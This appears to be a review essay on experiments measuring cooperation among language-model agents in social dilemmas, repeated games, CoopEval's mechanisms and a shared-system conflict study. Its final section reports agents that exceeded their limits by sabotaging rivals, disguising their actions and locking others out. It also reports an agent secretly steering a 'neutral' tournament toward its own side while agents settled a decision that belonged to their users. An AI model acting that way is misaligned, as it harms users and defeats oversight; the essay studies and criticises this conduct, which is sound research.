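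Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, about as often as in the ninth. Affonso reports that people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Affonso interprets the model's behavior as a sign that it values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not be applying backward induction here. The battery also includes the centipede game, which calls for the same kind of reasoning, so comparing each model's play in the two games would help to decide between these explanations.

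### How much the developer explains

Affonso states that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation does. The table cited for this lists only averages and ranges for each developer. A variance analysis would measure how much the spread between models shrinks when each model is compared with its own developer's average instead of the overall average.

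A model's developer explains about 40% of the variance in the published cooperation rates. But with 25 models in seven groups, three of which contain a single model, assigning the developers' names at random would explain 25% on average. Dividing the models into two groups, the nine larger and the 16 smaller, explains 36%, compared with about 4% by chance. The larger and smaller models also had different partners, so this split isn't a clean measure of capability. Still, it casts doubt on the claim that the developer is the dominant predictor.

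The evidence that reasoning had little effect is stronger, because two of the comparisons each use the same model with and without it. Reasoning lowered Haiku 4.5's rate by half a percentage point and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by two points.

The effect of model generation is less clear. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each release, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models cooperated more with each release, from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. If newer models were more capable at both companies, capability alone can't have caused both trends. Neither trend held for all of a company's models, though. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3 (48% and 23%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro (36% and 56%).

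Affonso suggests that the Claude models cooperate because of constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback that an AI gives according to written principles. Affonso concedes that the comparison can't establish this. The companies also differ in many other ways, and Haiku 4.5, another Claude model, cooperated less than GPT-4o Mini. To show that training is responsible, researchers would have to train one model in two ways and compare the results.

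### Lengthening the record of past rounds

The models in Affonso's ten-round games could look back on nine rounds at most. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the games to as many as 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds of moves and payoffs each agent's prompt listed: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. Developers usually treat the ability to handle a longer record as an improvement, so varying the record's length tests one kind of capability.

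Two or three copies of the same model played together. The prompt put the chance of another round at 99% and told each agent to maximise its own total payoff in the long run. Liu and colleagues tested seven openly available models in four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma paid 300, 200, 100 or 0 points.
- The public goods game had three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. If they differ, both receive the lower claim, with 2 added for the player who made it and 2 taken from the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
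- The trust game resembles a prisoner's dilemma but has different payoffs for the two roles.

The table compares cooperation rates with two visible rounds and with 80, when the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
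| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell the most for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. It cooperated 47% of the time with no history, 99% with one visible round and 21% with 80. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, the rate still fell from 87% with no history to 25% with 80 rounds. Five of the other six models cooperated almost every time once they could see any history.

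Larger size did not reliably prevent low cooperation. GPT-OSS-120B did much better than the smaller model in its family in the prisoner's dilemma, but with 80 rounds of history visible, it cooperated in only 4% of decisions in the public goods game and 7% in the trust game.

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed" by memory. This exaggerates how common collapse was, because they count every combination whose cooperation rate did not stay at 95% or above. One of these is Mistral-7B in the trust game, where the rate fell by only three percentage points. The strict definition of cooperation in the traveler's dilemma also makes one of the steepest drops look worse than it was. Qwen's cooperation rate in that game fell from 89% to 8%, but its average payoff fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, which suggests that both players had mostly settled on a claim of 4.

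### Why a longer record might hurt

In the proposed mechanism, an occasional defection provokes another. With a two-round window, both soon leave the prompt and the players can start afresh, but with an 80-round window they stay there along with every later retaliation, and the agents increasingly treat defection as the established pattern.

An agent that sees a longer record of past rounds is more likely to see an accidental defection. If each of two players defects by accident in 1% of rounds, a record of two rounds contains a defection about 4% of the time, and a record of 80 rounds contains one about 80% of the time. An agent that retaliates whenever it sees a defection would rarely do so with the short record and would do so most of the time with the long one. If nobody defects by accident, a longer record only shows more cooperation, which may be why five models held steady in the prisoner's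 dilemma.

In one of several tests of the mechanism, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game record at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, and it recovered less when they kept more of the real history. The length of the prompt therefore can't be the main problem. The test doesn't show that the agents were wrong to defect, though, since a sensible player would also treat a partner with 78 cooperative rounds differently from one with a long record of defection.

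In another test, three GPT-OSS-20B agents played the public goods game together, one with a short memory and two with long memories. The short-memory agent's cooperation rate was 33 percentage points higher than that of the others. Since all three were the same model, the difference came from how much of the game's history each could see.

Liu and colleagues also searched the agents' written reasoning for words about the future, such as "long-term" and "reputation", and words about risk and past patterns. When agents could see 80 past rounds, words about the future made up 50% of the keyword matches in the combinations that stayed cooperative, compared with 34% in the others. But agents that have cooperated for 80 rounds naturally write about continuing to cooperate, so the words may be a result of the cooperation rather than its cause.

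To test whether the style of reasoning itself affects cooperation, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. The rate also rose in three games that were not in the training examples: from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The model's scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming hardly changed.

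This is more direct evidence that training shapes cooperation than any comparison between companies' models, because the training starts from one model and leaves its general ability about the same. It is weaker evidence for the role of forward-looking reasoning. Liu and colleagues chose the training examples for the reasoning in them and not for the action taken, but 98% ended in cooperation, so Mistral may simply have learned to cooperate. It didn't just memorise the label of the cooperative option, which was A0 in the training examples and A3 in the traveler's dilemma. Pairing the trained model with a partner that always defects would show whether it reasons about consequences or cooperates regardless.

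### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

Outside the laboratory, an agent rarely gets a list of payoffs, and it often has to deal with strangers. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report on a 2024 contest meant to come closer to these conditions. Concordia is a simulation in which agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a program called the game master decides what happens. The contest used five families of scenarios:

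- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and must keep their own villagers on side.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages. A strike succeeds only if enough of them join, but each loses pay by striking.
- Friends with different preferences choose which pub to go to, and some pubs turn out to be closed.
- Contestants on a reality show talk and then play short games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

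Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on Google's small Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. The teams could change only the harness, the code around the model. The contest therefore compared harnesses, and its results don't show how cooperation varies with the model's capability.

The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners. Copies of the submitted agent formed the majority in some scenarios, while in others the agent joined a group with established habits. The partners included unconditional altruists, stubborn players and players who cooperated only if others did.

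Smith and colleagues converted each result to a scale from 0, the worst possible score in that scenario, to 1, the best. The average was 0.43. In one scenario the agents scored nearly 0.9, but in most they did poorly. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline, a simple "rational" agent.

Before the contest, the organisers labelled the scenarios with the skills they seemed to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline on persuasion, and the worst agents were especially weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

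These labels don't isolate the skills well. In the published list, only the pub scenarios are labelled for coordination and only the reality show for following conventions, so anything else that made those scenarios difficult would also lower the score for that skill. Some participants also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones, so their agents may have been overfitted to the public ones. At times the model produced no meaningful output. As in the information-sharing experiment, a low score may reflect incompetence as much as unwillingness to cooperate.

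### How one study finds 70% and another finds none

Tewolde and colleagues found that six recent models always defected in one-round dilemmas, while Affonso's four larger Claude models cooperated about 70% of the time. Different models can't be the whole explanation, because a single model can vary just as much. Here are results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Study | Conditions | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
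| Affonso | Ten games, mostly of ten announced rounds, with varied partners | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy of itself, no visible history | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same game, one visible round | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | Trust game with a copy of itself, 80 visible rounds | 7% |
| Piedrahita and colleagues | Public goods game with rewards and punishments | 94% of tokens contributed |

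Repetition seems to matter most. Liu and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Tewolde and colleagues, multiplied by 100, so the size of the temptation to defect can't explain why models cooperate in one game and defect in the other. In Liu and colleagues' game, the seven models' cooperation rates ranged from 3% to 82% when they could see no previous rounds, and were all at least 99% when they could see one.

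Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 3% of decisions when it could never see past rounds. Yet whenever the prompt promised a record of at least one round, its payoffs show that it cooperated from the first round, so the promise was apparently enough before there was any history to see. This is a sensible response, because players who can't see each other's moves can't reward or punish them. When Gemma answered without reasoning, it cooperated 99.9% of the time even with no history.

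Telling agents to maximise their payoff can encourage either cooperation or defection, depending on whether the game is repeated. Liu and colleagues told agents to maximise their long-run payoff and pointed out that the other player would see their choices and might react. In a repeated game, that comes close to telling them to cooperate, whereas telling an agent to maximise its own payoff in a single round amounts to telling it to defect. When the prompt states no goal, as in Affonso's example, a model has to choose its own, so habits from training can affect its decisions more. This could be one reason why models from different developers behaved so differently in that study.

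Payoffs probably matter as well, but the pooled results don't show how much. In Affonso's four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperator gets 4, 5, 6 or 7 points, while mutual cooperation always gives each player 3. In the version with 7, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points each, more than two who always cooperate, even though their cooperation rate is only 50%.

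The clearest evidence on wording comes from experiments that retold the same game as a different story. OpenAI's o1-mini free-rode less when Piedrahita and colleagues described a public goods game as a neighbourhood project. In Curvo and colleagues' experiments, models that had emptied a lake of fish kept a shared house clean. Affonso planned versions with cover stories and stated goals but did not run them at scale, so it is unclear whether the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano would persist if the story changed.

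## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts: the CoopEval comparison

Unlike most of the experiments so far, CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, tests the same models under different rules. When six models played social dilemmas for a single round, they captured 7% of what they could have gained by cooperating. When they could sign contracts that moved points between players, they captured 80%.

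The prompts told every agent to maximise its own points, both with and without these extra rules. CoopEval therefore tests whether models can recognise when cooperation would earn them more points, and provides little evidence about whether they care about the other players.

### The games and the models

Two of the four games are familiar: the prisoner's dilemma, here with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the three-player public goods game. In the other two, defection looks best only after a player considers what the other player will do.

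In the traveler's dilemma, which Liu and colleagues also used, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both get the lower number in points, and if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one also takes 2 points from the other. If both name 5, they get 5 points each. But a player who expects the other to name 5 does better by naming 4, which gives 6 points. If both players see this, each expects the other to name 4 and does better by naming 3, which gives 5 points instead of 4. The same reasoning then leads both to name 2, and they get only 2 points each.

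In the trust game, the first player has already handed $1 to the second and decides whether to invest another $4. The investment quadruples. Without seeing the first player's choice, the second decides whether to split the proceeds or keep them:

| | Second player shares | Second player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First player invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **First player holds back** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

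Keeping is dominant for the second player. The first player has no dominant choice, because investing is better if the second player shares and worse if the second player keeps. A first player who works out that the second will keep the money does not invest, and each player ends with 4 instead of 10.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two models), GPT-4o and the small Qwen3-30B. Tewolde and colleagues did not rank them by reasoning ability. Comparing the two versions of Gemini is the cleanest test of the effect of reasoning. GPT-4o, from May 2024, is the oldest of the six, and Qwen3-30B is the cheapest to run.

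GPT-4o was an exception to the one-round defection described earlier. It cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

### One dilemma under four sets of rules

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how each mechanism works.

**Repetition** lets the same two players meet again. As shown earlier, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 50%. CoopEval set that chance at 80% and showed each agent the last three rounds.

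**Reputation** gives each player a new partner every round. When A meets B, A sees what B and B's partners did in the last three rounds and how many points they got. If everyone defects against players with a defection on record, B faces the same calculation as in the repeated game, and the threshold is again one half.

But B may have defected against C because C had exploited someone else. If A sees only B's defection, A will punish B for punishing C. CoopEval therefore had a second version that also showed the earlier rounds of B's past partners, and of their partners, so that A could tell a justified defection from a greedy one.

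**A mediator** is a program that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A's payoffs are then:

| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **A delegates** | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating is never worse for A than cooperating or defecting on its own. If B plays alone, the mediator defects for A, which is what A would have chosen. If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by playing alone.

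**A contract** changes the payoffs themselves. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator an amount t. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − t by defecting, so cooperating is better when t is above 2. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better when t is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation dominant. With t = 3, the payoffs become:

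| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If both players cooperate, neither transfers any points. The contract takes effect only if both sign, but each has a reason to sign, since signing leads to 3 points and refusing leads back to 1.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, provided that further rounds are likely enough under repetition and reputation. As with repetition alone, everyone may still defect, for example if all the players refuse to sign a contract because they expect the others to refuse.

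### How much cooperation each mechanism produced

Each cell of the table gives the average points per player and, in brackets, the share of the possible gain that the models captured. Zero means they scored the same as if everyone had defected, and 100% means they scored the same as if everyone had cooperated.

| Rules | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average share |
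|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round only | 1.10 (10%) | 1.02 (3%) | 2.19 (6%) | 4.56 (9%) | 7% |
| Repetition | 1.77 (77%) | 1.17 (33%) | 3.08 (36%) | 9.31 (89%) | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 1.41 (41%) | 1.09 (17%) | 2.12 (4%) | 8.00 (67%) | 32% |
| Reputation, extended record | 1.36 (36%) | 1.05 (10%) | 2.07 (2%) | 6.55 (43%) | 23% |
| Mediator | 1.83 (83%) | 1.24 (47%) | 4.00 (67%) | 8.83 (81%) | 70% |
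| Contract | 1.84 (84%) | 1.44 (88%) | 4.13 (71%) | 8.67 (78%) | 80% |

In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the percentage is also the cooperation rate, because every cooperative choice adds the same amount to the group's total. In the trust game, it reflects only how often the first player invested, not whether the second player shared, because an investment gives the two players 20 points in total either way.

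Contracts had their clearest advantage in the public goods game, perhaps partly because a mediator needs every player to delegate at the moment of choice. If each of three players delegates 80% of the time, all three do so only about half the time. A contract also needs every player's agreement, but the models signed the winning contract more reliably than they delegated. Once it was in force, each player could gain by contributing, regardless of what the others did.

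### Which models benefited

The next table gives each model's own earnings on the same scale, averaged over the four games. A model can earn more by exploiting others or by receiving payments under a contract, so these scores are not cooperation rates, and some exceed 100%.

| Model | One round | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9% | 63% | 28% | 87% | 106% |
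| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13% | 65% | 20% | 85% | 114% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 38% | 86% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 33% | 76% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 9% | 54% | 40% | 58% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 34% | 24% | 45% |

The models differed most clearly when they could use mediators. Both versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 did well, while Qwen3-30B and especially GPT-4o often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. The agents could assign probabilities to actions instead of choosing one, and GPT-4o sometimes identified the dominant action but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". It lost points through this failure of competence.

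Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that the explanation is how easily an agent can read the situation. A contract states the new payoffs openly, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. But with reputation, an agent has to interpret a history, predict what its partner will do and decide how to respond. The payoff tables above are consistent with this. Under a good contract, A should cooperate whatever B does, and with a good mediator, A can safely delegate without predicting B's choice. Under repetition and reputation, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do.

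The models' written reasons fit this too. Under all four mechanisms, they most often cited maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. The same self-interest led them to defect in one round and to cooperate when cooperating raised their payoff. This supports part of the first expectation, that ability helps agents find cooperative arrangements, but only when the rules reward cooperation.

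Gemini earned similar amounts with and without written-out reasoning under every mechanism except reputation. The gap between the stronger and weaker models could come from age, size or training, and six models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Claude's low score under contracts comes mostly from the public goods game, where it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. But the margin of error on Claude's result is 0.62 points, so the low average may be due to a few unlucky games.

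Contracts can also be too complicated for some models. As a simpler check, Tewolde and colleagues included the stag hunt, in which cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator. Contracts were the only mechanism that did not solve it for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

### Why reputation did so poorly

Under the reputation mechanism, agents mentioned uncertainty about the other player's intentions in 58% of their decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. They were also less cooperative towards a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than towards one with no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected, so a few early defections could spread through the whole group. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, most models defected at least half the time in the first round.

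Showing agents more history reduced cooperation, although in theory it should help them recognise justified punishment. Liu and colleagues also found that longer records can reduce cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma with the partner's record, cooperation fell as the chance of another round rose, although in theory it should increase. Cooperation was 54% when the chance was 70%, 41% at 80% and 32% at 90%.

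Some of these differences are probably noise, because Tewolde and colleagues repeated each combination only three times. With the extended record, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.89 points when the record covered two rounds, 1.09 when it covered three and 1.80 when it covered four. It is hard to see why one extra round would sharply reduce cooperation and a second would restore it. Perhaps each group settles into cooperation or defection early on and stays there.

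An agent can also consider how similarly its partner makes decisions. If B tends to choose whatever A chooses, A's cooperation is a sign that B will cooperate too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a similarity score before they played. Cooperation generally rose with the score, but the effect varied drastically between models and was much harder to produce with more than two players. Tewolde adds that the effect changed little when the score came from arbitrary controls instead of a meaningful comparison. A dishonest agent could presumably exploit this by claiming to be similar.

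### Letting the agents write the rules

The agents in CoopEval had to design the mediators and contracts, though they never chose between the two. Each agent proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes became available. Each agent then decided whether to use it, by delegating to the mediator or signing the contract.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for both players to delegate. The rate was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. In each of those games, GPT-4o and one other model often proposed mediators that didn't work. A published prompt shows one bad design, a mediator that plays the same action whether one player delegates or both do. If that action is cooperation, a player who delegates alone can be exploited.

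Contracts were better still in the public goods game, where 94% of the proposals made contributing at least as good as free-riding in every case. The trust game was harder because its two players need different incentives, but a contract in CoopEval attaches one payment to each action. Claude's proposals worked 83% of the time there, and the other models' proposals worked between 50% and 67% of the time.

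In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time. A group therefore needed only one member to propose a good rule, as long as the rest recognised it. This is more hopeful for mixed groups than the fishery results, in which one or two weak models could empty the lake. But CoopEval had no version in which the researchers supplied a well-designed mediator or contract, so it can't show how much the models lost by relying on their own designs.

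### What happens when successful agents spread

People may replace agents that earn little with agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of the six models and updating each model's share 1,000 times. If $x_i$ is the share of model i and $u_i$ is its average payoff against the current mix, one update is

$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\,e^{0.1u_i}}{\sum_j x_j\,e^{0.1u_j}}.$$

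Without any mechanism, selection drove out GPT-4o, the one model that still cooperated, and the share of the possible gain fell from 7% to 2%. With the mechanisms, selection favoured cooperators. The share rose to 99% under repetition and to about 100% under both mediators and contracts. (The simulation couldn't include reputation, because it needs separate results for each pairing of models.)

No model changed its behaviour in this simulation. The high scores mean that some models cooperated almost perfectly with each other once the rest were gone. In the repeated public goods game, for example, the original mix captured 33% of the gain. Against the final population, Claude and both versions of Gemini each earned at least 1.49 of the possible 1.5 points, while the other three models earned 1.31 or less.

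Repeating the update 1,000 times also magnifies small differences. A model with a steady lead of a tenth of a point would grow about 22,000-fold relative to its rival. With three runs per pairing, chance may have decided some of the winners, but the gap between 2% and 99% is too large for chance alone to explain.

### An earlier test of reputation: the donor game

Reputation worked better for one model in 2024. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 copies of the same model play a donor game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so only agents that had heard of a donor's generosity could reward it.

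A donor saw the share of resources that the recipient had last given away, the share that the recipient of that gift had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. After the 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own versions and joined the next generation. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs per model.

Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations in three of their five runs. GPT-4o's became less generous in all five. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved in several runs before cooperation crashed. The starting point may have mattered for Claude, because average donations in the first generation were 50%, 53% and 54% in the three successful runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. (Hammond and colleagues' description of Claude as cooperating in 80–90% of cases throughout is therefore too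 rosy.)

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend some of their own resources to reduce a recipient's. Claude's populations did somewhat better with this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's populations used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer, another case in which punishment destroyed resources the group could have shared.

In the donor game, unlike in CoopEval, a longer chain of information helped. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and did not emerge at all among Gemini agents. Inherited strategies may explain the difference from CoopEval. By the tenth generation, one Claude agent had a detailed formula that weighed each gift in the chain and cut donations to stingy agents, and its successors could learn similar rules from the survivors. CoopEval's agents received histories with no agreed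 way of reading them, which Tewolde mentions as a possible reason for their poor results. The agents in the donor game also shared one underlying model, which may have made it easier to settle on common rules.

### Enforcement and goodwill

Mediators and contracts worked in CoopEval partly because the simulation enforced them perfectly and at no cost. It tracked every action, transferred points automatically and could not be bribed. Outside a simulation, someone has to verify what the agents did and make them pay. Payment also can't make up for some losses, such as the loss of an item its owner is emotionally attached to, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge.

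Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, come closer to this problem. In their game, two agents cross a board of coloured squares and often need each other's chips to pay for their moves. They can promise to cover each other's moves later, but nothing stops them from breaking the promise. The researchers therefore let the agents negotiate enforceable contracts before the game, and found that these can improve results over ordinary trading. One version turns the agreement into code. In another, a separate language model reads the whole negotiation at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move. Wyse and colleagues argue that AI agents particularly need outside enforcement because people can create them and shut them down at will, which leaves them with little reputation to protect.

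Tewolde and colleagues point out that repetition needs no enforcer, and its result rose to 99% under selection. That is a good reply where the same agents keep meeting, but repetition helps less with one-off deals between strangers, where contracts would be most useful. Online marketplaces and payment services already enforce some agreements between people, so needing an enforcer isn't unrealistic, but it limits where the 80% result applies. CoopEval also used ordinary models rather than agents built to cheat. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) addresses that gap by simulating a marketplace with sanctions, a judicial mechanism and deliberately hostile agents.

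A deeper objection is that these mechanisms reward self-interest and create no goodwill. Tewolde replies that a platform's operator often can't control the agents' values, because the agents come from different companies and serve different users. The operator can change the platform's rules much more easily. Goodwill without protection also did badly in CoopEval, where selection eliminated the only model that sometimes cooperated unprompted.

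This reply is convincing for markets and shared services, where a designer can foresee the main temptations. But the rules do nothing in situations that nobody foresaw. The one-round results suggest that most of these models would go back to defecting there if told only to maximise their own points. The rules can also support harmful cooperation. For example, two sellers could use the same kind of contract to fine whichever cuts its price first, without giving their customers a vote.

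## Agents with conflicting orders on a shared computer system

CoopEval's contracts worked partly because the simulation enforced them. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), agents had to settle disputes themselves during hours of programming work. The main experiment gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible orders for one program. Every model tested resorted to sabotage, but copies of Mythos 5, from Anthropic's most capable line, ended 98% of their runs in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

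Anthropic does not accept these figures as strong evidence that capable agents cooperate more. Some of its strongest models locked their rivals out of the system before they made peace.

### Three orders for one program

Each of the three agents had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and an order to rewrite a Python program on a fourth machine that all three could reach. One agent was told to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At the start, no agent knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

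The agents disagreed about the language, but none of them could finish while the others kept undoing its work. This makes the situation a mixed-motive game, although it differs from the prisoner's dilemma. It is closer to the game of chicken, in which the worst result for both players comes when neither gives way. Here is a version for two agents, with points chosen only for illustration:

| | B stands down | B keeps fighting |
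|---|---|---|
| **A stands down** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **A keeps fighting** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B stands down, A does better by fighting on and finishing its own version. But if B fights, A does better by giving way, because endless conflict leaves both with nothing. Neither action is dominant, so A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do.

Capability can help an agent cooperate with B or overpower it. An agent that understands why B is interfering can propose that both stop, while one skilled at running computer systems can make it impossible for B to fight. The agents in the experiment had the second option because they had administrator rights on the shared machine.

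### From suspicion to force, withdrawal or truce

The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their changes and assumed the other agents were doing it on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage their rivals', and both sides escalated. Some also disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. In a settlement by force, one agent took away the others' access. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent gave up and refused to escalate further. A truce required all three agents to agree, either to stand down or to resolve the dispute another way. In the remaining runs, the agents never reached a settlement.

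Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each had dozens of runs still unresolved after four hours. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and were not hostile. They left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity", and admitted that it had not.

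The gap between Mythos 5 and the oldest models is far too large to be due to chance. However, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the gap doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in practice. Anthropic created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents unusually broad permissions. The company says behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design but doesn't describe the case.

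Every agent also faced copies of itself. When a Mythos 5 agent offers a truce to another Mythos 5 agent, its partner is likely to think of the same solution. A truce might be harder to reach among three agents from different companies, or between a Mythos 5 agent and two copies of Opus 4.6. In the fishery, strong agents could not always save a lake they shared with a weaker model.

### Why Anthropic separates capability from prosocial behaviour

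The count of truces records only how each run ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic says that Mythos-class models "often" locked out other agents before resolving the conflict productively. It concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action more quickly.

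One Mythos Preview agent considered removing the other agents' access, which it described as "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed that harm against a conflict that would leave the system unusable, and did not treat the harm alone as a reason to rule out force.

It is debatable how much a reversed lockout should count against a model. An agent that has locked out its rivals has already won, so it gives up an advantage by letting them back in, which is some evidence of a cooperative disposition. But on a system in real use, the lockout would already have interrupted other people's work, and nothing outside the agent ensured that it would undo the lockout.

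In the experiment, greater capability came with more truces but didn't remove the willingness to use force first. Anthropic describes this result as "orthogonality" between prosociality and other capabilities, which is too strong. If the two were unrelated, we would expect little difference in truces between the older and newer models.

Part of the improvement may come from skill at considering what others want and how they will react. Anthropic suspects that successful coordination requires this, and it blames the worst escalation by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their failure to do it. That fits the first expectation, that better understanding helps agents cooperate. Anthropic also points to judgement about when to stop and defer to a human, which an agent could lack even if it were very good at predicting its rivals.

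Training is another possible cause. *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a short LessWrong post with the same title as the study, guesses that Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. The post offers no evidence, but the idea is plausible because Liu and colleagues made a small model far more cooperative through fine-tuning while hardly changing its general ability. Anthropic could distinguish between the explanations by running the same conflict with versions of Mythos 5 from before and after any such training.

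### Self-serving tournaments and the users who lost

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament. They would compare the performance of the versions in each language, and the winner would keep the program. This looks like a fair way to end a dispute and resembles the contracts that CoopEval's agents wrote for themselves.

In one run, the Rust agent expected Rust to win and looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral enough for the others to accept. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to appear to be searching for a favourable measure. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up control of the program.

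*The Agents Called a Truce* objects that this truce failed two of the three users. Their agents abandoned their orders, and no user agreed to the tournament. One reply is that the orders were incompatible, so at least two users would lose however the conflict ended. A tournament also does less damage than a lockout.

But the agents made a decision that belonged to their users. The user who wanted TypeScript might have chosen it because their staff already knew the language, which would make a speed test irrelevant. The agents could have stopped and asked, as agents in other runs did when they called for a human. That kind of truce protects all three users because it leaves the choice of language open.

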